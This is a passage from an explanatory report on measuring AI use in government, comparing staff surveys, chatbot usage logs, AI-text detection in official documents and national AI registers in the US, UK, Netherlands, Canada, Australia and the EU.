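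## Measuring how much staff use AI

Purchase records can show that an agency's staff have access to a chatbot, but not how many of them use it. To find out, researchers can ask employees, read the software's logs, or look for signs of AI in the documents an agency publishes. These methods can give very different answers. GSA used the first two methods to measure use of its own chatbot in spring 2025. In the survey, 74% of respondents said they had used it, while the logs showed that 35% of staff had.

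### What surveys ask

The polling company Gallup regularly asks US workers how often they use AI in their role. The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* lists seven possible answers, from daily to never. The five in between are a few times a week, month or year, once a year, and less often than that. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employed adults between 4 and 19 February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026). Half of them used AI at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week, and 13% daily. The headline figure of 50% therefore includes people who may use AI only a few times a year.

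Gallup's results for public employees come from the last quarter of 2025. Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, reports that 43% used AI at least a few times a year, up from 17% in mid-2023 and 28% in mid-2024. Only 21% used it several times a week or more. The choice of threshold even changes which sector is ahead:

| Gallup, last quarter of 2025 | Public sector | Private sector |
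|---|---|---|
| Several times a week or more | 21% | 25% |
| Less often, but at least a few times a year | 22% | 16% |
| Any of these | 43% | 41% |

The public sector's two-point lead in the share of employees who use AI at all could be due to chance. If 3,000 public employees had answered, the margin of error on the 43% alone would be nearly two points.

These figures also aren't comparable with Gallup's national totals. The Common Sense reports that 46% of all workers used AI in the quarter before February, but a combined figure for the two sectors has to fall between 41% and 43%. The national total must therefore include other workers, such as the self-employed, or come from a different sample. Gallup's 43% for the public sector also includes state employees, so it is not an estimate for federal agencies.

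Support from managers is linked much more strongly to frequent use than to occasional use. In public bodies that had adopted AI, 88% of employees with strong support from their managers used it at least occasionally, compared with 78% of those with low support. For frequent use, the shares were 65% and 37%. An agency that tracked only whether staff used AI at least occasionally would therefore miss most of the difference. The survey can't show that support caused the difference, because managers may encourage AI when their staff already use it.

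Survey answers also depend on what employees count as AI. Anton Dahbura, an AI expert at Johns Hopkins University, said in WCBM's *AI use on the job rising, but fast adoption faces speed bumps* that Gallup probably undercounts use because workers may not notice the AI inside business software. A question about "chatbots such as ChatGPT or Copilot" would get more consistent answers, but it would leave out many other kinds of AI, such as translation tools and fraud scores.

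### Who answers

GSA is one of the few agencies that have published both survey results and logs for the same tool. It launched its internal chatbot, GSA chat, on 21 March 2025 and analysed the logs for the first five weeks. From 5 May to 2 June it also ran an online survey open to all staff, and 281 people (about 2.5% of the workforce) replied. The last column below is calculated from GSA's other figures.

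| Use of GSA chat | Share of staff, from logs | Share of survey replies | Approximate response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 65% | 26% | 1% |
| Tried it | 24% | 38% | 4% |
| Weekly | 9% | 22% | 6% |
| Daily | 2% | 14% | 17% |

On these figures, daily users were about 17 times as likely to answer the survey as people who had never opened the chatbot. GSA acknowledges that frequent users were more likely to take part. Timing could also explain some of the difference, because the survey closed more than five weeks after the logs ended and more staff may have tried the tool by then.

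An agency with both logs and a survey can use the logs to correct the survey. Here, the correction lowers the estimated share of staff who had used any generative AI from 88% to about 70%. Of the 281 respondents, 33 had used none, and all 33 were among the 72 who had never used GSA chat. Those 72 were 26% of respondents, but people who had never used GSA chat made up 65% of staff. Since 46% of the 72 had used no generative AI, the corrected share of non-users is 46% × 65%, or 30%. The 70% estimate is probably still too high, since staff with no interest in AI had little reason to answer a survey about it.

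In June 2026, GSA's deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, also gave a figure of 70%, but for the share of the workforce that now uses AI regularly. FedManager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use* quotes him as saying this was up from 15% at the start of the Trump administration. GSA's chatbot did not exist then, so the 15% cannot have come from its logs. The 70% can't be compared with the 11% of staff who used the chatbot at least weekly in spring 2025, because "regularly" is not defined. GSA had earlier claimed that half its staff used the chatbot on an average day. For that to be true, daily use would have to have grown about 25-fold from the level in the chatbot's logs.

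### Unsanctioned use

Surveys are the main way to measure staff use of AI tools that an agency has not approved, because the agency's own logs do not record it. Surveys are likely to undercount this use, because employees who use a personal account for work may fear discipline and doubt that a survey run by their employer is anonymous.

Others may not know whether their use is allowed. When GSA asked staff what training they wanted, those who avoided AI altogether most often chose information about what they could and could not use GSA chat for. This topic was also among the top choices of those who had used the chatbot once or weekly. Official rules can also be unclear. In a February 2026 policy, the Department of the Interior (2026) lists personal chatbot accounts, free or paid, as examples of public AI tools, and calls it "best practice" to prioritise tools inside agency-approved boundaries.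 Employees could disagree about whether this wording forbids personal accounts or only discourages them.

It is therefore better to ask staff what they did than whether they broke a rule. "In the past month, did you use a personal AI account for any work task?" has a clearer answer than "Have you used unauthorised AI?" In GSA's survey, 39 people had not tried the agency's chatbot but had used other AI tools. The survey asked about tools including Gemini and ChatGPT, so some of the 39 may have used an approved service and others a personal account.

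A list experiment can reduce staff's fear of being caught. The researcher randomly divides staff into two groups and gives one group four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week". The other group gets the same four plus "I used a personal AI account for work". Everyone reports only how many statements are true, not which ones. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% of staff used a personal account. If only 18% admit to it when asked directly, the 12-point gap is an estimate of under-reporting. These estimates are imprecise. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the 30% could easily be nine points either way.

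The Pentagon's figures suggest that unsanctioned use can be large, though the evidence is indirect. Officials say about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before it launched its own platform in December 2025. That is roughly 2% of its 3.5 million personnel. Around the same time, 21% of public employees told Gallup they used AI several times a week. Soldiers have different jobs from most public employees, and Gallup's question covers more than chatbots. Even so, many staff outside the Pentagon's count were probably using other AI tools. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said staff took to the new platform because they already used AI in their private lives. Some of the growth since then may be people moving from personal accounts to an official one.

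### What usage logs count

An AI tool's log normally records each account, when it was active and the prompts (requests) the person sent. Officials can use these records to count everyone who has ever used the tool, count active users in a stated period, or calculate the average number of prompts per user. The cumulative count of everyone who has ever used the tool is the least informative, because it can only rise and it includes people who tried the tool once or have since left the agency.

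Officials have given a series of figures for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, without always making clear which of these they meant:

- **February 2026:** A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that there had been "1.1 million unique users" to date.
- **May:** The research and engineering office posted on LinkedIn that 1.3 million users had sent more than 57 million prompts, as CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports.
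- **12 June:** Michael said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026).
- **Late June:** The Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's current name for itself, wrote that over 1.6 million personnel "have used" the platform.
- **22 September:** James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that 1.7 million had used it and that about half a million seemed to do so nearly every day. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported both numbers.
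- **24 September:** The Pentagon's top AI officer put the number of users in a single week at more than 2 million, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

Michael's 1.5 million was almost certainly a cumulative count. It falls between the totals for May and late June, and the number of prompts makes it implausible as a daily figure. Users sent an average of about half a million prompts per working day over the roughly 115 working days from the launch to the May post. Even if each user sent only one prompt a day, there would have been only about half a million daily users on average. That average would have had to triple within weeks to reach 1.5 million. The press still repeated the claim, and The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) referred to "1.5 million daily users".

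The two September figures also conflict, because the weekly user count is higher than the total number of people who had ever used the platform. Mazol's total may have been out of date, since the Pentagon had added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August, or the weekly number may count something other than people. Until the department publishes definitions, Mazol's half a million is the most useful figure for regular use. It equals 17% of the 3 million personnel he cited, or 14% of the 3.5 million Michael cited.

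Averages can also be misleading. The May figures work out to an average of 44 prompts per user since launch, or about two a week, but the typical user may have sent far fewer. If nine people send six prompts each and one sends 400, the average is about 45 and the median is six. GSA published the median for its own chatbot, which was six prompts in five weeks.

To compare two tools, the usage figures also have to cover the same length of time and count the same unit. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) says that over 10,000 of its staff have had more than 3 million chats with its chatbot, or about 300 each. CDC describes itself as the first federal agency to launch such a tool for all staff, so its total has had longer to grow, and a single chat may contain many prompts. These numbers are not enough to show whether CDC employees use AI far more than Pentagon employees.

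### StateChat and USAi

The State Department's chatbot, StateChat, has reached "62,000 employees at 98% adoption across global posts", according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. The fund, which pays for government IT projects, put $18.2 million into this one. The 98% is the share of diplomatic posts that have adopted the tool (MeriTalk, 2026), so it doesn't measure how many employees use it. An embassy with 500 staff could count as one adopting post even if only a few of them use StateChat.

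The 62,000 users are 78% of the 80,000-person workforce given by the fund, or 62% of the roughly 100,000 reported by PYMNTS. The total is more than twice the department's count of US civilian employees, so it must include many locally hired staff or contractors. No period is stated for the count of users.

The fund's estimate of time saved gives a rough idea of regular use. Users reported saving an average of two hours a week, and the total for the "top use cases" is 20,000 hours a week. That works out to 10,000 people, or 16% of the 62,000. The number of weekly users could be higher, because the total leaves out less common uses. The fund also projects savings of nearly 2 million hours for 2026, which would require about 19,000 people to save two hours every week.

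Estimates of hours saved are a poor substitute for logs because agencies calculate them so differently. CDC's estimate of 41,460 hours comes to about 50 seconds per chat. GSA's total of about 900,000 hours includes about 500,000 from employees who reported that AI could improve or eliminate a process.

Officials have mostly measured use of USAi, GSA's shared platform, by counting agencies. Lynch said in June 2026 that more than 25 were using it. MeriTalk (2026) reported that GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year, while FedManager, apparently covering the same speech, reported 16, so one of them may have misheard. An agency with ten people testing the platform counts the same as one with 10,000 daily users.

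Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said the USAi platform gives each agency full access to its usage data and that GSA would publish the results of the first six months, according to Nextgov's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026). In May he told an audience that the data showed a wide gap between heavy and light users. Asking what return agencies get from giving everyone a chatbot, he said that "fundamentally, we don't know" (MeriTalk, 2026). Logs for each agency, with weekly users and the median number of prompts, would be far more useful to outsiders than a list of participants.

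### The Copilot trials

The UK government defined its measures more clearly. From 30 September to 31 December 2024, it gave Microsoft 365 Copilot licences to 20,000 employees at 12 organisations. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) defines an active user as someone who interacted with Copilot at least once in the previous 30 days, and the adoption rate as active users divided by licence holders. The rate rose to 83% in October and stayed at around 80% for the rest of the trial.

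One interaction in 30 days is a lenient test of active use, and the rate covers only people who had a licence. The logs also covered only 14,500 of the 20,000 participants. If 80% of those 14,500 were active, or 11,600 people, the rate for all 20,000 would be 58% if none of the others used Copilot and 86% if all of them did. The actual rate is probably closer to 80% than to either extreme, but only if the participants missing from the logs resembled the rest.

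Use varied widely between applications. At peak use, 71% of licence holders were active in Teams, Microsoft's meeting and messaging software, but only 24% in PowerPoint and 23% in Excel. An agency that wants to know whether staff use AI to analyse data would learn little from the overall rate.

The trial's survey had 7,115 replies, and respondents again reported heavier use than the logs recorded. In the survey, 39% said they used Copilot several times a day, 43% said several times a week, and only 2% said they had never used it. In the logs, about 20% of licence holders had no interaction in a typical month. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, because someone who tried Copilot in October and then gave up would count as inactive in the December logs but not as a non-user in the survey. The rest is probably because heavier users were more likely to reply, as at GSA.

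High use does not show that a tool helps. Trial participants estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade, which had 1,000 of the licences, ran its own evaluation, which *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025) describes. According to *Microsoft Copilot Study* (Ticong, 2025), the evaluation combined usage data with diaries and interviews, and found satisfaction among staff but no evidence of productivity gains. The Australian Government also ran a government-wide trial of Copilot. Its *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* includes supporting data tables, which make it easier for outsiders to check a headline rate.

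### Traces in published text

Unlike surveys and logs, published documents don't require the agency's cooperation, which makes them attractive for studying military bodies and foreign governments. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) collected 3,068 documents from four US and six Chinese official sources and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. Pangram divides a document into passages, classifies each one and returns the share classified as AI-generated, from 0 to 1.

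Documents from 2021, before ChatGPT, served as a baseline for documents from 2024, 2025 and 2026 up to 25 April. The 2021 scores were close to zero for every source. By 2026 the average was 0.05 for the US sources (95% interval 0.01 to 0.11) and 0.07 for the Chinese ones (0.02 to 0.12). These are average shares of text, not of staff, so 0.05 could mean that AI wrote one document in 20 or a small part of all of them.

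| Source | Documents from 2026 | Average share flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper (commentary) | 100 | 0.14 | 0.09–0.21 |
| China's internet regulator | 100 | 0.13 | 0.07–0.19 |
| China's science ministry | 42 | 0.11 | 0.02–0.21 |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 0.10 | 0.04–0.17 |
| News from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | 13 | 0.08 | 0.00–0.20 |
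| Federal Register documents mentioning AI | 86 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.03 |
| Chinese State Council documents mentioning AI | 19 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Chinese official policy commentary mentioning AI | 100 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Chinese ministry documents mentioning AI | 65 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
| White House science office news | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.00 |

Only the first four sources have intervals that exclude zero. The White House result rests on only five documents, although it looks like the most certain in the table. Atkinson and O'Bryan calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling the documents, and resampling five zeros can only produce zeros. If 20% of the office's news items contained AI text, a sample of five would still have a one-in-three chance of including none of them.

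The researchers concluded that AI writing in the United States appears mostly in publications "downstream of policy work", while in China it appears closer to that work. Genre explains the results at least as well. Formal rules and notices scored near zero in both countries, while news, essays and newspaper commentary scored higher. The main exception is the Chinese government's official policy commentary, which scored 0.01. The national averages also depend heavily on which sources the researchers chose. Without *Military Review*, the US average would fall from 0.05 to 0.03. The difference between the two countries is well within the margin of error, so it is not evidence of a Chinese lead.

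Text traces can reveal AI use that official logs miss, because they do not depend on which tool the writer used. *Military Review* averaged 0.04 in 2025, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.07, but GenAI.mil launched only in December of that year, so some of the journal's contributors were probably using other tools. It is less clear whether this counts as unsanctioned use by the Army, since the journal publishes essays by outside researchers as well as serving officers.

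The figure for *PLA Daily* rose from 0.01 in 2024 to 0.16 in 2025, the same year that journalists found Chinese military tenders naming DeepSeek. The newspaper is better evidence of actual AI use than the tenders, but only for the people who write its commentary.

Larger text studies have mostly examined other kinds of writing. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite an estimate by Liang and colleagues that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews written for AI conferences soon after ChatGPT's release. Ansari and colleagues applied several detectors to over 40,000 news articles. An informal analysis by Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, extended the approach to US federal court opinions, which are closer to government writing.

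### Correcting for detector errors

A detector wrongly flags some human writing and misses some AI writing. If both error rates are known, an analyst can correct for them:

*True share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)*

The false-positive rate is the share of human text that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of AI text that it flags. The formula works because the observed share includes both correctly flagged AI text and wrongly flagged human text.

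The detector flagged 13% of text from China's internet regulator as AI-written in 2026. The average for the regulator's 2021 documents was 1%, which can serve as the false-positive rate because hardly any official text was AI-written then. If the detector catches 80% of AI text in this kind of document, the true share in 2026 is (13 − 1) ÷ (80 − 1), or about 15%.

The detection rate is much harder to measure than the false-positive rate, because no set of official documents from any past year is known to be AI-written. Researchers would have to create one by having staff draft typical documents with AI and edit them as they normally would. If heavy editing cut the detection rate to 40%, the same observed 13% would imply a true share of 31%. Results from a detector's own marketing tests are unlikely to apply to such documents. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite independent evaluations that rank Pangram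 as the best commercial detector, but they acknowledge limited independent evidence of its accuracy in Chinese. Pangram also helped fund their study.

Even with a perfect correction, detectors would measure only AI use that leaves traces in the text. They would miss an official who asks a chatbot to summarise 40 reports and then writes the memo alone, but they might find strong traces when an official writes a full draft and asks the chatbot to fix the grammar. Detectors cannot yet reliably separate drafting from editing, and a writer can hide AI use by paraphrasing the chatbot's text. If agencies learn that outsiders are scanning their documents, they might start paraphrasing routinely, and a falling score could then reflect better disguise rather than less AI use.

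Detector scores are also a bad basis for accusing anyone. Suppose AI wrote 20 of an agency's 1,000 notices, and a detector catches 80% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. It would flag 16 of the AI-written notices and about 10 written by people, so nearly four in ten of the flagged notices would be false alarms. Atkinson and O'Bryan recommend scanning a fixed set of sources every month and using any change to decide where to look more closely, for example by conducting interviews or searching purchasing records.

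## Using the public AI registers of other countries

In mid-2026 the US inventory had 3,611 entries, the Dutch algorithm register had 1,507 and the UK's collection of algorithmic records had 133. These counts can't be used to compare how much AI each government uses, because the registers cover different things. The US lists almost every kind of AI use, including planned and abandoned projects. The Netherlands lists algorithms, some of which are not AI. The UK lists only tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with the public directly.

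Counting only the systems in operation can be enough to reverse a ranking of countries by number of register entries. About 91% of the Dutch entries with a known stage are in operation. If the rest are similar, the Dutch register lists roughly 1,370 working systems. The US inventory has between 1,040 and 1,378 deployed entries. The Dutch register is less than half as long, but it seems to list about as many working systems, or more. It also accepts entries from municipalities, while the US inventory covers only federal agencies.

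### A comparison covering 72 countries

The three totals come from *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026), which compiled 8,368 records. In June and July 2026, Das and Guha searched country by country for public lists of government AI and found 17 national ones. They left out three, from Australia, China and India, because they could not obtain the underlying data. They then added two international collections, one from Public Sector Tech Watch, which mainly covers Europe, and one that combines lists from the Policy Innovation Lab and the US Agency for International Development.

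The records cover 72 countries, but this doesn't show that 72 governments publish registers. Two international collections supply the records for 65 countries, and the comparison includes only 14 national lists. The 8,368 records are also not a count of distinct systems, because a record can describe a system, a use case or an application, and the same system can appear in more than one source. Singapore's list is a set of technology offers, nearly half of them from the National University of Singapore, so it may be a better guide to what researchers have developed than to what ministries use.

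To compare the 16 sources, Das and Guha matched their columns by meaning and ended up with 23 fields. All 16 sources give a system's name and the organisation responsible for it, 15 give the type of technology, and 14 give a description and the stage of development. Very few ask about matters that would help someone challenge a decision:

| Information | Sources that ask for it |
|---|---|
| How to appeal | United States |
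| Risks | Netherlands, United States |
| Legal basis | France, Netherlands |
| External evaluation | France, United States |

### Never asked or left blank

Das and Guha count two causes of missing answers separately. "Structural omission" means that the register has no field for the answer, and "reporting omission" means that the field exists but the agency left it empty. A British record with no information on appeals is a structural omission, because the UK form has no field that Das and Guha could match to an appeal process. The gap could be a fair criticism of whoever designed the form, but not of the department that filled it in.

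The 16 sources and 23 fields make 368 combinations of source and field, but the information was requested in only 187 of them. Of those 187, 115 were complete for every record and 24 were filled in for less than half of the records.

Completion rates can make a poor register look good. Argentina's rate was 100%, and the US rate was 54.9%, the lowest of all. But Argentina's list has only five of the 23 fields, while the US inventory has 21. A typical US entry has answers in about 11 or 12 fields (21 × 54.9%), more than twice as many as an Argentine one. It is best to report both the number of fields and the share of them that agencies fill in.

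Das and Guha cite the appeal process as a field with a low completion rate, but US agencies have to answer that question only for deployed high-impact uses, so many of those blanks may not be failures to report.

### Two lists for the same country

Seven countries have both a national list and entries in an international collection. Das and Guha used names, organisations, web links, dates and descriptions to find 490 possible matches, then read them all and confirmed 81. These are the five countries with at least one match:

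| Country | Entries in national list | Entries in international collection | Confirmed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 |
| United States | 3,611 | 10 | 1 |

The British lists are almost the same length but have only six confirmed entries in common. Together they contain up to 262 different tools, about twice as many as either list alone. The international collection has 129 tools with no confirmed match in the official list, but some may fall outside the UK standard and others may appear in the official list under different names. Das and Guha had no complete set of correct matches, so they could not estimate how many matches they had missed.

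The 129 unmatched entries are still useful as leads. An analyst can ask the organisation behind each one whether the tool is still in use, whether the UK's duty covers it, and if so, where its record is.

Even in Norway, the systems that appear in both Public Sector Tech Watch and the national list are not a fair sample of the country's AI. Pilots make up 69% of them, compared with 35% of the Norwegian entries in Public Sector Tech Watch that are missing from the national list. New trials and other tools that attract attention may be more likely to appear in both.

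### No sign of a common format

If governments were copying each other's registers, newer ones might resemble one another. Das and Guha tested this by dividing the number of fields two registers share by the number that appear in either. Two registers with ten fields each, seven of them in common, would score 7 ÷ 13, or 0.54. The average across all 120 pairs was 0.53.

Pairs that started within two years of each other averaged 0.540, compared with 0.504 for pairs further apart. Randomly shuffling the start dates produced a gap at least this large about 18% of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The similarities showed no clear regional pattern either. Chile and Colombia had the most similar lists, but the next most similar pair was Mexico's list and the mainly European collection.

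The test covered only 16 sources, so it could have missed a modest trend. But for now, an analyst has to compare registers field by field, much as they would to handle the changing questions in the US inventory.

### Nearly every government uses AI, but few require a list

The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of 36 member countries use AI in at least one area of government. This is a low bar, because a country counts if it uses AI anywhere in internal processes, public services, policymaking or oversight. Thirty-one countries used it in internal processes, the most common area, and 13 used it in policymaking. The figures come from a survey of OECD members' governments, mostly wealthy democracies, and cover 2023 and 2024.

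Of the 36 participating countries, only three (Australia, Canada and Estonia) required agencies to add their AI to a central list. Another ten had a list that agencies could choose to contribute to, and the other 23 had no central list. Germany did not take part, nor did the United States, which has the longest inventory in Das and Guha's comparison.

A central list is not necessarily public. Australia has one of the three compulsory lists, but Das and Guha could not use its library of use cases because access requires special membership. The OECD found open registers in six countries: Canada, Estonia, France, South Korea, the Netherlands and the UK. Canada's AI Register first appeared in November 2025, after the survey period, so the OECD must have counted something else, possibly Canada's published impact assessments.

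Estonia's list has almost 170 use cases from nearly 60 institutions. The OECD questions how complete most open registers can be, because contributing to the lists behind them is usually optional.

### United Kingdom

The UK published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021 as a voluntary form. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use it, and in December 2024 it published rules on which organisations and tools the duty covers. According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, by 2025 the duty covered central departments and arm's-length bodies (public organisations that operate at some distance from ministers). The rest of the public sector is only encouraged to use the standard. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*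 lets organisations withhold information that could endanger health and safety, harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people "game" a process.

The National Audit Office, which audits government for parliament, reported in March 2024 that the standard was not widely used. Of the 87 government bodies it surveyed, about 32 (37%) said they had deployed AI. *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs, repeated those findings and criticised the slow progress. The committee asked the responsible department to report within six months on which departments were complying.

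The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. This implies there were about six in May 2024, far fewer than the number of bodies that had told the auditors they were using AI. Some of those bodies' tools would not have needed a record, but others probably would have.

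| Date | Published records | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 6 | Calculated from UK government figures |
| January 2025 | 33 | Public Accounts Committee |
| May 2025 | 59 | UK government |
| Mid-2026 | 133 | Das and Guha |

The number of records rose about 22-fold in two years, mostly because departments started writing them. In 2025 departments promised to publish records by the end of the year for all the tools covered by the standard that they had identified by March. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that they met this target and that the total number of records had reached 125 by April 2026.

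The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* overstates what the target achieves when it says that meeting it gives "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. The target left out arm's-length bodies, even though the duty covers them. It also left out tools adopted after March 2025 and any that departments had overlooked. Neither source gives the number of tools identified, and the departments that had to publish the records also drew up the list of tools.

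The published records are thorough. In Das and Guha's comparison, agencies had filled in nearly every field on the UK form. The main uncertainty is how many tools have no record.

### Netherlands

The Dutch register is much longer than the British one, although Dutch public bodies have no general legal duty to fill it in. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national auditor, checked the register against its own count of AI systems. It found 433 systems at 70 central government organisations, and only about 5% of the systems were in the register.

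The auditors asked organisations which systems they had, then checked whether the register listed them. Most registers lack this kind of check. The organisations may not have reported all their systems, so the register's true coverage could have been even lower.

The register has grown since then. The OECD reported over 1,300 algorithms, and Das and Guha found 1,507 entries a few months later. These totals cannot be used to update the auditors' result, because the register also covers municipalities and algorithms that are not AI. Dividing 1,507 by 433, for example, would give a coverage of 348%. Only a new search for central government's AI systems would show whether coverage has improved.

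Large gaps may remain in the register, though the evidence is weak. Das and Guha could match only nine of the 168 Dutch entries in Public Sector Tech Watch to the register, or about 5%. The auditors' figure was also about 5%, but this is probably a coincidence, since the two tests covered different organisations and the later one could easily have missed matches.

### Canada

Canada published its first AI Register on 28 November 2025. The register covers more than 400 systems at 42 institutions, from early research to tools in daily use, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). It leaves out AI inside low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers and virtual assistants.

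Canadian officials built their register mostly from information the government already had. According to the Government of Canada, the sources included impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and responses to access-to-information requests. The last two can reveal systems that a department might not have volunteered. But each source was designed for a different purpose, so many entries are incomplete.

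*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 44% of the systems were in development and 39%, or about 160, were in regular operation. Government employees were the intended users of 86% of the systems, and 24% of entries did not specify what data the system used. The 42 institutions in the register are about a fifth of the more than 200 in the federal government, and the register does not show whether the others have no AI or were not covered.

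The study's main criticism is that the register describes the technology but gives little information about the people who use it. For example, Fuzzy Search is a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods. The tool draws on 28 government collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry does not explain whether officers must act on a flag or may ignore it, which makes a great difference to the traveller. Entries also rarely mention staff training or error rates.

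Das, Tessono and colleagues also looked for Chinook, software that the immigration department uses to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. They could not find it by name. It may be in the register under another name, or the government may not classify it as AI. Either way, someone who was refused a visa and had read about Chinook in the news would not find it.

They argue that the register itself shapes what people think of as AI and who they hold responsible for it. This is an interpretation based on the researchers' own coding of the descriptions, and their evidence that entries omit basic facts is stronger. The government presented this version as a "minimum viable product", an early release for gathering feedback. Scassa similarly describes it in *Canada's proposed AI Register* as a starting point for discussion, so its gaps may not be permanent.

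Canada's separate requirement to publish impact assessments has a worse record. Das, Tessono and colleagues cite a count by the Starling Centre at Western University that found public government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12. The requirement covers only systems that make or support certain administrative decisions, so some of the rest may not have needed an assessment.

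Canada is due to replace its AI register by the end of 2026. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* says the new register should cover what data each system uses, how the model was trained and what measures are in place against bias. The draft was on schedule in June, after a public consultation from January to March.

### Australia

Since February 2025, most Australian federal bodies have had to publish a statement describing how they use AI. In *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) checked whether they had done so. They excluded the exempt defence and intelligence bodies, and one that had been restructured, from an initial list of 194. They searched the websites of the remaining 173 and had found 101 statements (58%) by November 2025.

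The true rate could be higher, because some statements are hard to find. The ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes a separate study, led by University of Sydney researchers, which found that many agencies did not make their statements easy to find. But a statement that trained researchers cannot find on the agency's own website is of little use to the public.

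These statements cannot be used to count AI systems, because each one describes an agency's AI as a whole. They can show which topics agencies discuss. Pan and colleagues labelled every sentence by subject and calculated the share of statements that covered each one:

| Subject | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Compliance with rules | 100% |
| How the agency monitors its AI | 92% |
| Areas of work in which it uses AI | 80% |
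| Effects on the public | 74% |
| What the agency means by AI | 41% |

The missing definitions matter because agencies can decide what counts as AI in ways readers might not expect. The Australian Taxation Office, for example, does not count analytics based on fixed rules. Pan and colleagues point out that an agency could use data to learn a set of rules, freeze them and run them as ordinary software. The agency would not have to report the system, even though the rules could carry over errors from the original data.

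Statements can also cover a topic without explaining it. Welfare agencies often promise that a person makes the final decision, but generally do not describe how that person reviews the AI's output or how often they overrule it. Small agencies may refer readers to the larger department that runs their computers, so a reader may need both statements to understand the small agency's use of AI.

### European Union

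Public authorities in the EU will not have to enter their high-risk systems in the EU database until the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. The version passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of those rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for areas such as welfare, policing and migration. Under the original text, authorities also have until August 2030 to make the systems they already use comply.

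For some years, the database will therefore be a poor measure of how much AI authorities use. An older system could be missing because its deadline has not arrived, and a sudden rise in entries could be due to a deadline rather than authorities adopting more AI. National registers remain more useful in the meantime, but Das and Guha's results suggest that their entries will not fit easily into one European format.

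### What goes with better reporting

A legal duty alone does not seem to produce good reporting. Nine months after Australia's duty took effect, researchers could find statements from only 58% of the agencies it covered. Almost a year after the UK announced its duty, there were only 33 records. The Dutch register shows that a list can be long without a duty.

Follow-up by a central team looks more promising. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who worked on introducing the UK standard, says in the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit" their records, so her team made a plan for working with departments. The UK later set the end-of-2025 deadline and offered public bodies sessions to help them identify their tools. The number of records almost quadrupled between January 2025 and April 2026.

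It is impossible to tell which of these steps made the difference. Within about a year, the UK also published its rules on scope, revised the form and faced criticism from MPs. Departments may have responded to any or all of these.

Shorter forms tend to get fuller answers, but often because they leave out the most important questions. Das and Guha suggest that all registers share a small set of core fields, including an identification number, the responsible organisation, the stage and the date of the last update. Governments could then add sections on topics such as risk and appeals. This seems sensible, though nobody has tested whether agencies would fill in the extra sections.

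The national checks also measured different things, so we cannot use them to rank the designs. British auditors asked organisations whether they used AI, Dutch auditors looked for individual systems in the register, and the Australian researchers searched for documents. The Dutch figure of 5% and the Australian figure of 58% are both low, but an Australian statement covers an agency's AI as a whole, which makes it much easier to produce than a Dutch register entry for every system.

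Canada's new register could provide better evidence, because it will allow a comparison within one country. An analyst could link its entries to the original 409 and see which systems disappear, which blanks departments fill in, and how many of the missing institutions join.

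## Combining the sources to estimate the gap

No single source covers all of an agency's AI, so an analyst has to combine several to measure how far the agency's practice differs from policy. The analyst can also use the overlap between two sources to estimate how many uses appear in neither.

### Joining the records of one agency

A simple way to join the sources is to build a table with one row per system and one column per source. Part of the table for an invented benefits agency might look like this:

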